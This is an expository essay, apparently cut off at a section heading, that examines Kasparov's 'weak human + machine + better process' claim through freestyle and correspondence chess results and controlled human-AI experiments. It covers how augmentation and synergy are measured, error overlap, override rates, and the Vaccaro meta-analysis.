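# Process design versus model strength when people and machines review together

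## Kasparov's claim and what it would take to prove it

People and machines now share many judgements that people used to make alone. Radiologists read scans that a program has already scored, mathematicians check proofs written by language models, and staff at AI companies decide whether a new model is safe to release, relying partly on other models to test it. These joint reviews can improve through better participants or through better rules for working together. The best-known argument for improving the rules comes from chess.

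Garry Kasparov became world champion in 1985 and lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could use a chess program during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before, but the match with programs ended 3–3, and he concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. He made a broader claim in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for the New York Review of Books, based on a 2005 online tournament won by two amateurs with three computers. He wrote that "[w]eak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it even more remarkable that the amateurs had also beaten strong players who used machines with a worse process.

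### Two comparisons

The claim makes two comparisons that need different evidence. The comparison with a strong computer tests whether people add anything to a machine that already plays well alone. The comparison with strong players tests whether a good process can make up for a lack of skill when both sides have machines. Either could hold without the other. For example, amateurs might beat grandmasters by playing whatever the machine recommends while the grandmasters keep overruling it. The amateurs' process would then be better, but the machine would do just as well without them.

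One tournament could hardly settle either point, because the winners differed from their rivals in people, hardware and method. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions, so it is unclear whether he meant a process or a talent. If it was a process, another team should be able to follow it. A cleaner test would keep the same people and machines and change only the rules for how they work together.

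Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, came close to such a test. Human experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read pairs of abstracts, one from a real neuroscience study and the other a copy with altered results, and tried to pick the real one. The models did slightly better than the experts. When the researchers combined the answers with a formula that weighted each one by the confidence behind it, adding a person improved every team of models. When they removed confidence from the formula and changed nothing else, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. The benefit of adding a person therefore depended on the combining rule in this task, but in a second experiment, on recognising objects in distorted images, teams of people and machines did equally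 well with or without the confidence weights.

### What belongs to a process

Process means the rules by which people and machines share a task. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the term "interaction protocol" for much the same thing. An interaction protocol specifies how the person consults the machine and integrates its output, and it stays fixed from case to case. A process has at least seven parts, illustrated here with invented rules for reading scans.

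| Part of the process | What the rule settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Which cases or sub-tasks go to whom | The program handles plainly normal scans and a radiologist reads the rest |
| Order of judgement | Who answers first | The radiologist records a diagnosis before seeing the program's |
| Independence | Who may see whose answer | Two radiologists read without conferring |
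| Combining rule | How several answers become one | The more confident answer wins |
| Checking | Who looks for errors, and where | A third reader examines every disagreement |
| Time | How long a judgement may take | Each flagged scan gets ten minutes |
| Final authority | Who decides when disagreement remains | The senior radiologist signs the report |

There are reasons besides accuracy to choose one rule over another. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) want people to sign off on consequential decisions because a machine cannot bear responsibility for harm. They also recommend explicit thresholds for when a person should defer to the machine and when to override it. From here on, "override" means that the person replaces the machine's answer with another.

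### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a combination has done well depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, speak of augmentation when the combination does better than the person alone, and of synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write both as differences between scores on the same outcome:

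augmentation = score of the combination − score of the person alone

synergy = score of the combination − the higher of the two solo scores

The machine's solo score on those cases is its model strength. A study that leaves it out can measure only augmentation. Suppose people score 70 unaided and 80 with a machine's help. The combined score is 5 points better than the machine's if the machine alone would have scored 75, but 10 points worse if it would have scored 90. The published result, a rise from 70 to 80, is the same either way. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people whose adviser is more accurate than they are can raise their scores just by always following the advice.

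Researchers often don't test the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, and the experimenters had also tested the AI alone for only 171 of them. Where they had, the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Without that test, researchers can't make Kasparov's comparison with a strong computer. His comparison with strong players also becomes hard to interpret, because nobody can tell whether the team did better because of its process or because it deferred to the machine.

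A study can legitimately omit the machine-alone comparison in some cases. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of chess players who learn from a machine and later play without it. The outcome is what the players have learned, and the machine has no score on that. Where the law requires a person to decide, the practical question may also be whether the machine helps that person decide better. But neither case supports a claim that a person and a machine together beat the machine alone.

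### A worked example

Suppose the machine alone gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and the person alone gets 800. Their best possible joint score depends on their error overlap, the share of cases that both get wrong. If their errors are independent, the person also fails on a fifth of the machine's 100 errors, so both are wrong on 20 cases. A perfect chooser, who always sides with whichever is right, would then get 980. If instead the person also fails on every case the machine gets wrong, both are wrong on 100 cases and the perfect chooser gets only 900, so no rule for picking between the two answers can produce synergy.

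Real reviewers don't always choose correctly between their own answer and the machine's. With independent errors, the person and the machine disagree on 260 cases, of which the machine gets 180 right and the person 80. Suppose the person reviews the machine's answers and overrides 120 of them, correcting 50 errors but replacing 70 correct answers with wrong ones. Together they get 900 + 50 − 70 = 880 cases right, which is 80 more than the person alone but 20 fewer than the machine alone. This is augmentation without synergy. The reviewer has some sense of where the machine goes wrong, since 42% of these overrides are right, compared with 31% if they were picked at random from the disagreements. But overrides improve on the machine alone only if more than half of them are right.

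Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved this as a general result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the machine is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes the final one, then synergy occurs exactly when overrides correct more errors than they introduce. They also reanalysed seven clinical studies, one of which resembles the example above. Twelve radiologists diagnosed knee lesions from MRI scans, then saw a simulated AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final diagnoses were right 77% of the time.

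Over 1,548 readings, the radiologists kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times, and they were right in 202 of these and wrong in 238. The radiologist and the AI were both initially wrong in only 83 readings, so someone who always chose correctly between them would have scored 95%. That left plenty of room for synergy, but the radiologists did not achieve it by using their own judgment about when to trust the AI. In three more of the seven studies, the combination also did worse than the AI alone, and overrides again introduced more errors than they corrected. In the three studies that did show synergy, overrides corrected more errors than they introduced.

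Automation bias, or accepting a machine's answer that one's own judgement or the evidence should have rejected, explains little of the loss in the knee study. The radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The common warning not to trust the machine too much would have addressed the smaller problem.

How much errors overlap in practice is less certain. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that they tend to be correlated. Instructing the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The neuroscience experiment is more encouraging. Its models resembled one another more than they resembled the experts, and pairing a model with a person worked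 better than pairing two models.

Reviewers who work separately cannot copy each other, but they may still make the same errors. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, a person and a machine may both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. The person may also treat the machine's advice as entirely new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know, and so count the shared evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, at moderate levels of overlap, a weak machine leaves its user worse off than no machine at all, even though its advice contains some new information.

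### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

A review is high-stakes when some possible errors are rare but very costly and the decision is hard to undo. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that keeping people in such reviews may make sense even if the machine is more accurate on average, provided that those people catch the rare errors that matter most.

The 1,000 cases can illustrate this too. Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a disastrous one does 100, and 5 of the machine's 100 errors are disastrous. The machine alone then does 95 + 500 = 595 units of harm. If the 50 errors the reviewer corrects include those 5, and the 70 the reviewer introduces are all ordinary, the combination makes 120 ordinary errors and does 120 units of harm. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, but harm falls by four-fifths. The reverse can also happen. If the machine made only ordinary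 errors and 5 of the 70 the reviewer introduced were disastrous, accuracy would still fall to 88%, but harm would rise from 100 to 615.

Rare errors are also hard to observe. Some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 used as few as 15 distinct images, and an error that occurs once in 200 cases probably won't appear in a set that small. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a combination may beat both of its members on average but do worse on some group of patients or applicants, and that it may beat both and still be poor if both were poor to begin with.

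When a decision can't be reversed, any checking has to come before it. A hospital that can recall a patient next week can leave some checks until then, but a company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make the model work) can't take back the copies that others have downloaded.

### Answer keys and open-ended judgements

All of these calculations need an answer key, which is an agreed correct answer or a later outcome used to score the judgement. In chess, it is the result of the game. For a scan, it may be a tissue sample or the consensus of several specialists. Even then, the key is usually available only after the decision. Ferrario and colleagues observe that synergy can be established only after the fact, and that a person who had the correct answer when deciding would not need the machine's. A judgement is open-ended if no answer key exists when the decision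 must be made, as with whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A disaster might later show that the answer should have been no, but a year without one would not show that the reasoning behind a yes was sound.

Without an answer key, people also find it harder to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that feedback was the cause. The finding is consistent with the worked example, where the outcome depends on knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is hard to learn without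 ever seeing the right answer.

Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside others such as how well it works when the machine changes. Their argument concerns a fixed process and a given prediction task. Someone defending a process for open-ended judgements therefore has to cite its record on tasks with known answers and show that those tasks are similar enough for the record to count.

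## Freestyle and correspondence chess, 2005 to 2026

Freestyle chess allows any kind of help during a game, including engines (programs that play chess), databases and other people. A "centaur" is a person or team that consults engines but chooses the moves. From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS series, on the online server of the German software company ChessBase. Kasparov based his claim on the first tournament. The later ones had stronger engines and different time limits.

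### The 2005 tournament

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire won the 2005 freestyle tournament under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about three points in a thousand games. Cramton and Stephen used three computers and four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger) and won the four-game final 2.5 to 1.5. Their opponents, the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600, also had computers.

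Some engines played without human help, so the tournament allows a rough version of Kasparov's comparison with a strong computer. The best known was Hydra, a purpose-built machine from Abu Dhabi. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) shows that ZackS scored 6.5 points in the eight-round main event, while a 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5. A 32-processor Hydra with some human help scored 4, but its team had installed a new version two days before the start and had not fully tested it. Hydra was strong enough to beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5 later that month, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005).

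The comparison with strong players is less clear. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and ZackS was the only team of untitled people. The remaining quarter-finalist was an engine on a four-processor server, which lost to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. In *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. ZackS won the final four days later. The tournament still did not show that strong players in general used their machines badly, because most of the teams that got far had a strong player.

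### How the amateurs worked

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the games, preparing openings they already knew well, looking up their opponents' habits in a database, and learning how each engine tended to evaluate certain types of position. Stephen told ChessBase during the event that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server.

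During a game they went through roughly the same steps for each difficult move:

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves on which the engines agreed.
2. Each of them analysed different candidates.
3. When one of them found a strong continuation, they studied it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.
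4. They chose the move themselves, sometimes against the engines' advice.

The third game of the final illustrates this. Dobrov had surprised them with his opening in the first game, so they switched to a backup opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found months earlier in a correspondence game, in a position that opening books considered fine for Black. By then they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds. On move 23 almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they played a queen move because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. They won, but the engines' move might have won too, so the result does not show whether overriding the engines helped.

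The method also had gaps. In the quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), they argued with each other over a promising position, failed to find the best continuation and soon had only an equal game. In another game of that match, they could not evaluate a complicated position in the time available and nearly lost. They describe no rule for settling disagreements between themselves or between the engines.

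Another team could copy the four steps but could not easily gain the experience of 10,000 games. The result could also have been luck, since one win decided the title and the other three games of the final were draws. Still, the tournament showed that players with very low ratings could win such an event, which few people had expected. Spectators had speculated that Kasparov was helping the team.

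The same players' later results partly test whether their first victory was a fluke. ChessBase's *Fall of the Favourites in PAL/CSS Freestyle* (2006) reports that they tried again repeatedly but "couldn't keep it up". It lists Stephen among the finalists of October 2006, but by then he was competing under another name as an engine player. In June 2007 ZackS came 54th of 112. By then their rivals had read about the method and everyone had better engines, so the decline does not prove that the first victory was a fluke. Placings in these short events also varied a lot. Anson Williams of England, for example, came 83rd in the June 2007 tournament and won the next one that year.

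### Time as part of the process

Engines did better in the second tournament, in spring 2006. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, writes in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) that the winning team, Zor_champ, relied on Hydra. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master, came second with Rybka, an engine he had written, and Rybka without assistance came third. According to ChessBase's *Freestyle tournament* (2006), four of the eight finalists were pure engines. The winning entry still involved a human, since ChessBase described its operator as an expert in computer chess who built his own opening books and played as a centaur.

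Rajlich and Rybka together finished second in the final, and Rybka alone finished third. This is close to a comparison that most studies of people and machines leave out, between the same engine with and without a person. But Rajlich wrote Rybka, so he was not a typical user, and one result in one final is little evidence either way.

The organisers thought the faster clock was part of the explanation. In 2006 each player had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, compared with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds in 2005. Over a 60-move game, that is 50 seconds per move instead of 75. An engine can spend all of that time calculating, while a centaur must also read the output, compare engines, discuss and enter the move. The organisers returned to the slower clock for the third tournament to give "the human component more opportunity for analysis" (ChessBase, 2006). Whether the same people improve or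 weaken the play of the same engines could therefore depend on the time control.

| Event | Clock per player | Average time per move in a 60-move game | Engines without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 60 min + 15 sec per move | 75 sec | 1 of 8 quarter-finalists |
| Spring 2006 | 45 min + 5 sec per move | 50 sec | 4 of 8 finalists |
| June 2007 | 60 min + 15 sec per move | 75 sec | 5 of 10 finalists |
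| 2014 | 90 min + 15 sec per move | 105 sec | 42.5 points from 96 games against centaurs |

More thinking time did not restore the advantage centaurs had over engines in 2005. In the June 2007 qualifier, Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, finished first among 112 entrants with 6.5 points from eight games. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) lists five engine-only players among the ten who reached the final. About half of all entrants had let their engines play automatically, so centaurs and engines were about equally likely to qualify in that event.

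In the final, by contrast, the 32-processor machine came sixth, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rajlich won, this time with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the main openings. Nickel had predicted that the final would be harder for the machine because its opponents would prepare for it. When he played it in the qualifier, he did not know whether his opponent was an engine or a centaur. In the final, players knew their opponents in advance and could look for openings that a particular engine handled badly. He later wrote that, across the whole series, the centaurs' advantage had been greater in round-robin events than in tournaments with pairings made at short notice.

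### Judging the moves instead of the results

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves that centaurs and engines had played. This reduced the effects of luck and the choice of opponents, and it let him compare players who had never met.

Regan measured the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice and the average error, meaning how much worse the chosen moves were than Stockfish's best moves by its own evaluation. His third measure scaled this error according to how far ahead one side already was, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions. He excluded positions in which one side was ahead by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

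He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. About half of the engine performances came from official championships and half from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. Freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places for matching moves and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the engines on the two error measures, because the CEGT engines did so well.

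Measures of this kind can disagree because a move that differs from Stockfish's choice may be much worse or almost as good. Suppose one player matches 7 moves in 10 and loses half a pawn on each of the others, while another matches 6 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the others. The first player matches more often but has an average error of 0.15 pawns per move, compared with 0.04 for the second. The size of the errors probably matters more for winning games than the number of matches.

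The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, or three minutes per move. Regan gives a range of freestyle time controls from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Centaurs therefore came close to the engines despite having less time, which is a better result than the error measures alone suggest. But the comparison does not show how the same engines would have performed at freestyle time controls.

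The choice of engine as judge can also bias the results. In an earlier version of the study, Regan used Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so he switched to Stockfish to reduce that bias. Freestyle players still led in matching moves even after he added engines from the following five years.

### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The best head-to-head figures come from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a much longer event in which 30 players met each other once over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, players could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* counts 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, scoring 53.5 points to the engines' 42.5.

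They had White, the side that moves first, in 54 of those games and Black in 42. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so if they had played each color equally often, their overall score would have been about 54% instead of 56%. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing in that phase. This fits the earlier tournaments, in which much of the success came from preparation.

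The lead was also small enough that chance could explain it. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, 37 decisive games would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22 against Cryptic, an engine that two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful hardware. Their whole lead came from the other 66 games.

Williams won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Both were known mainly as centaurs, who made up most of the field. The final table ranks the players but does not separate the games they played as centaurs from those they left to an engine, so it cannot be used to update the score of 53.5 to 42.5.

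Nickel also explains that people could still compare engines that disagreed, choose between moves with equal evaluations, and direct the analysis towards promising lines. One game shows how much this direction could matter. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, had a winning queen check, but several engines rated the position as about equal. The win depended on giving up a rook for a gain that came about ten moves later. Günes trusted the engines, exchanged queens and drew.

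In tests after the game, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the winning check first, and Stockfish took three. When the testers played the check and the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his decision. If he had followed a rule to play the most forcing lines a few moves forward before accepting an equal evaluation, he could have found the win with the engines he had.

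People could also prepare for an engine's habits. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the runner-up chose an opening for his game against an automatic engine because he thought it gave him better winning chances against that kind of opponent. This advantage comes from exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, so it would not carry over to a task in which nobody is trying to do that.

Human participation also had drawbacks. An engine playing alone calculates replies during its opponent's time and loses no seconds entering moves. Juan Molina's *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) lists the blunders in the event, in which he played. Five clearly changed a result: two mouse slips, one mistaken input, one engine bug and one loss from a known drawn position. The list also includes a player who resigned under time pressure because he wrongly thought he had blundered. When strong engines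 make most games end in draws, a few such accidents can decide the standings.

### A strong player with a weaker engine

Kasparov's claim suggests that good cooperation can make up for a weaker machine. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested this in a four-game match in July 2014, using a 2008 version of Rybka rated about 3050 against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. With that gap, Rybka alone should score about 20%. Naroditsky could move the pieces around on his computer as he analysed, and Stockfish had no opening book.

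He lost the first two games, and in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* he describes both kinds of mistake a reviewer can make, accepting a bad suggestion and rejecting a good one. In the first game he followed Rybka's top suggestion without thinking and lost a pawn. Later he no longer trusted Rybka and rejected a correct suggestion. In the second game he held a closed position for more than 50 moves, then quickly played a move that Rybka briefly rated best. The move lost the game, and he thought he would have rejected it if he had considered the position himself.

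Two games are too few to measure strength, and Rybka did not play Stockfish on its own for comparison. But the games do show why choosing is a separate skill from playing. Naroditsky knew far more chess than Cramton or Stephen, but he still had no dependable rule for when to follow the engine.

### Which people made good centaurs

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared the same players' performance in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs in freestyle tournaments. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary in *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), they found no correspondence between the two. They concluded that centaurs need different skills from chess players, and suggested that these might be technical, such as analysing data or configuring the engine.

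The freestyle results are mixed on how much chess skill mattered. In 2005, titled players took most of the quarter-final places. No grandmaster qualified for the final in June 2007, although three International Masters did. The engines had improved in between, so chess skill may have counted for less by 2007.

The finding supports the part of Kasparov's claim about weak and strong players, but players deferring to their engines could also explain it. If all the centaurs had played their engines' first choices, the differences between them would have come from hardware, opening preparation and luck.

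Centaurs won all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, even though pure engines made up half the finalists in at least two of them. This is evidence that the people contributed something, but it does not show whether they did so during the games, as Kasparov's account suggests, or beforehand, by preparing openings and setting up the machines.

### An experiment on the rule for choosing

Shoresh and Loewenstein changed only the rule for combining the players, a test that no tournament provides. They replaced the person with Maia, a neural network that was trained on human games and plays like a strong amateur rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, a network that had learned only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead at future moves. Together they played against Stockfish.

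When Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two moves. The researchers tested several managers over 1,000 games each, playing both colours from 500 opening positions. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the results.

In the first experiment Maia and Leela were almost equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
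|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent | 0.80 |

Choosing between Maia and Leela at random gave a score between their individual scores, so a manager had to know something about when each player was better to achieve synergy. Every manager in the table achieved it.

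Giving the manager more chess knowledge soon stopped helping the team. The strongest engine used as a manager would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as a manager it could raise the team only to about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it chose moves that were good only if a strong player followed them up. The team's later moves had to come from Maia and Leela, which could not always follow up well enough. The manager trained on results did better than the expert engine did as a manager. Its input was the position on the board, without the two suggested moves, and it learned in which positions each partner tended to do better.

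This is good evidence that the choosing rule can matter by itself, at least in a simulation. The researchers then made Leela stronger in three steps, leaving Maia unchanged and adjusting Stockfish so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. Both the expert engine and the trained manager still produced synergy at the first step, but neither did at the second or third.

The oracle still scored well above Leela alone at every step. It rarely chose the weaker partner's move, so a few decisions seem to have accounted for much of the possible gain. Maia could therefore still help as the gap widened, but the managers could no longer find the moves where it did. Training also became harder because there were fewer such moves to learn from.

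The oracle's score overstates what a real team could achieve because the oracle, unlike any human centaur, could run the game forward against a full model of the opponent. The experiment also used a network in place of a person, and a real centaur can do more than choose between two finished suggestions. Günes, for example, could have found his win by asking the engines a better question, which none of these managers could do.

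### Whether centaurs outlived the freestyle years

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had presented freestyle chess as a model for working with machines, doubted that the centaurs' advantage would last much longer. Engines had improved so much that he found it hard to see any large benefit from adding a person. In a 2017 interview with Cowen, Kasparov said he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best computers.

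Results from that year support Cowen. In the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, the engine Zor came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament cannot settle whether Kasparov is right, and that was also true in 2005. His condition also makes the claim hard to test, because after any defeat someone can say that the centaur had the wrong operator. To make it testable, Kasparov would have had to name the operator, or the rules an operator should follow, before the games.

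In 2010 he had emphasised that the winners were weak players with a good process. His later claim depends on finding the right operator, so it puts more weight on talent, and we can infer less from it about what an ordinary team could gain by changing its rules.

### Correspondence chess and the ceiling of draws

Correspondence chess gives people the most time to contribute. Players may take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. If the centaurs of 2006 had mainly lacked time, correspondence players should have kept an advantage for longer.

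Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by researching more thoroughly than his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time preferred castling, which led to an ending where he would be a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the defender could block the position and draw, so he played a rook move that led to a different ending, which he could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endings apart.

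He attributes the end of this period to neural-network engines. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such accidents, only one of the remaining 120 games in the final was decisive, a draw rate of about 99%. The event lasted more than two years.

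Edwards wrote in 2023 that strong correspondence tournaments were regularly finishing without a single win, and that the federation had discussed a new tie-break rule because of this. He thinks accountants, doctors and lawyers will face similar pressure within a decade.

But we can't directly measure how much the people contributed from a tournament full of draws. Every serious entrant uses engines, so the results only compare teams of people and engines with each other. If every team gained equally from its human member, their games could still all be drawn. Only games against engines playing alone, with similar hardware and time, would measure what the people add.

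Even that comparison might fail from the normal starting position. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If an engine alone never makes one, it will score 50% against any opponent that also avoids them, and so will a centaur with better judgement. The results will then show zero synergy, even if the centaur understands more positions correctly.

One of Edwards's drawn games in the final suggests what such hidden understanding might look like. Playing White against Sergey Osipov, he planned to force Black to advance a pawn in several stages, until White's rooks could break through. After he settled on the plan, the first advance came quickly, but the next took 37 more moves. He believed he could force another, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried something else and drew anyway.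 Nobody tested whether his original plan would have worked, so this is only a possible human contribution.

In correspondence chess, human insight that adds no points has no practical benefit for a player who only wants to score. The difference between adding insight and adding points matters more for Edwards's prediction about other professions. A doctor or lawyer who makes better judgements than a machine can still produce a better outcome, because those jobs have no rule that turns nearly equal performances into the same result. Human influence on chess scores has fallen partly because engines are stronger and partly because chess has such a rule.

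Organisers could reduce the second problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does to keep strong engines from drawing every game. They could give centaurs and engines the same openings, let each side play both colours, and keep the hardware and clock equal. They could then vary the centaurs' rules for consulting the engine. Recent research has done little of this. Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 and found human–AI collaboration less explored than topics such as how players and programs evaluate positions and select moves.

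## What controlled experiments find across many tasks

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give the same cases to people, to a machine, and to people using the machine. These experiments therefore often show how the same machine performs with and without a person, which few chess tournaments do. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled such experiments, is the broadest test so far of whether a person adds anything to a strong machine.

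### The 2024 meta-analysis

The review covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which people and an AI system worked on a task together. A paper qualified only if it reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and supplied 370 results, since many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

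The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, so the raw scores were not comparable. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one average is 2.3 points lower than the other. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

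On average, people working with an AI did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (synergy of −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people working without one (augmentation of 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). Leaving the task to whichever was stronger would therefore have been better still on average. The augmentation figure may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that studies with large gains were more likely to be published. The synergy results showed no such pattern.

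Although the average is negative, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 results on decision tasks scored by accuracy.

### Who was better alone

In the experiments, synergy clearly depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone, and on whether the task was to decide something or to create something.

| Results | Number | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
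|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was better alone in two-thirds of the results. If that share had been half, a simple average of the first two rows would put synergy at about −0.04 instead of −0.23. A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised this problem with an early draft, arguing that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well, and that average synergy will become rarer as the technology improves, even if people remain useful for catching rare errors.

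One experiment in the collection shows the effect of relative strength unusually well, because the researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Only the bird task produced synergy, meaning that the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

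Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. There may also be a simpler reason. People who mostly keep their own answers will score close to what they score alone. Those who were already better than the machine need only accept a few good corrections to achieve synergy, while those who were much worse would have to give up most of their own answers just to match it.

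The evidence on creative tasks is weaker. The difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant, but the average effect for creating comes from 34 results and could be zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, called human-AI combinations "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently" on many creative tasks, a stronger claim than that average supports. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit combinations because it mixes parts that need human knowledge with routine parts that a machine can fill in.

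Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference to synergy, though researchers had put a lot of effort into both.

### Nearly all the experiments used one design

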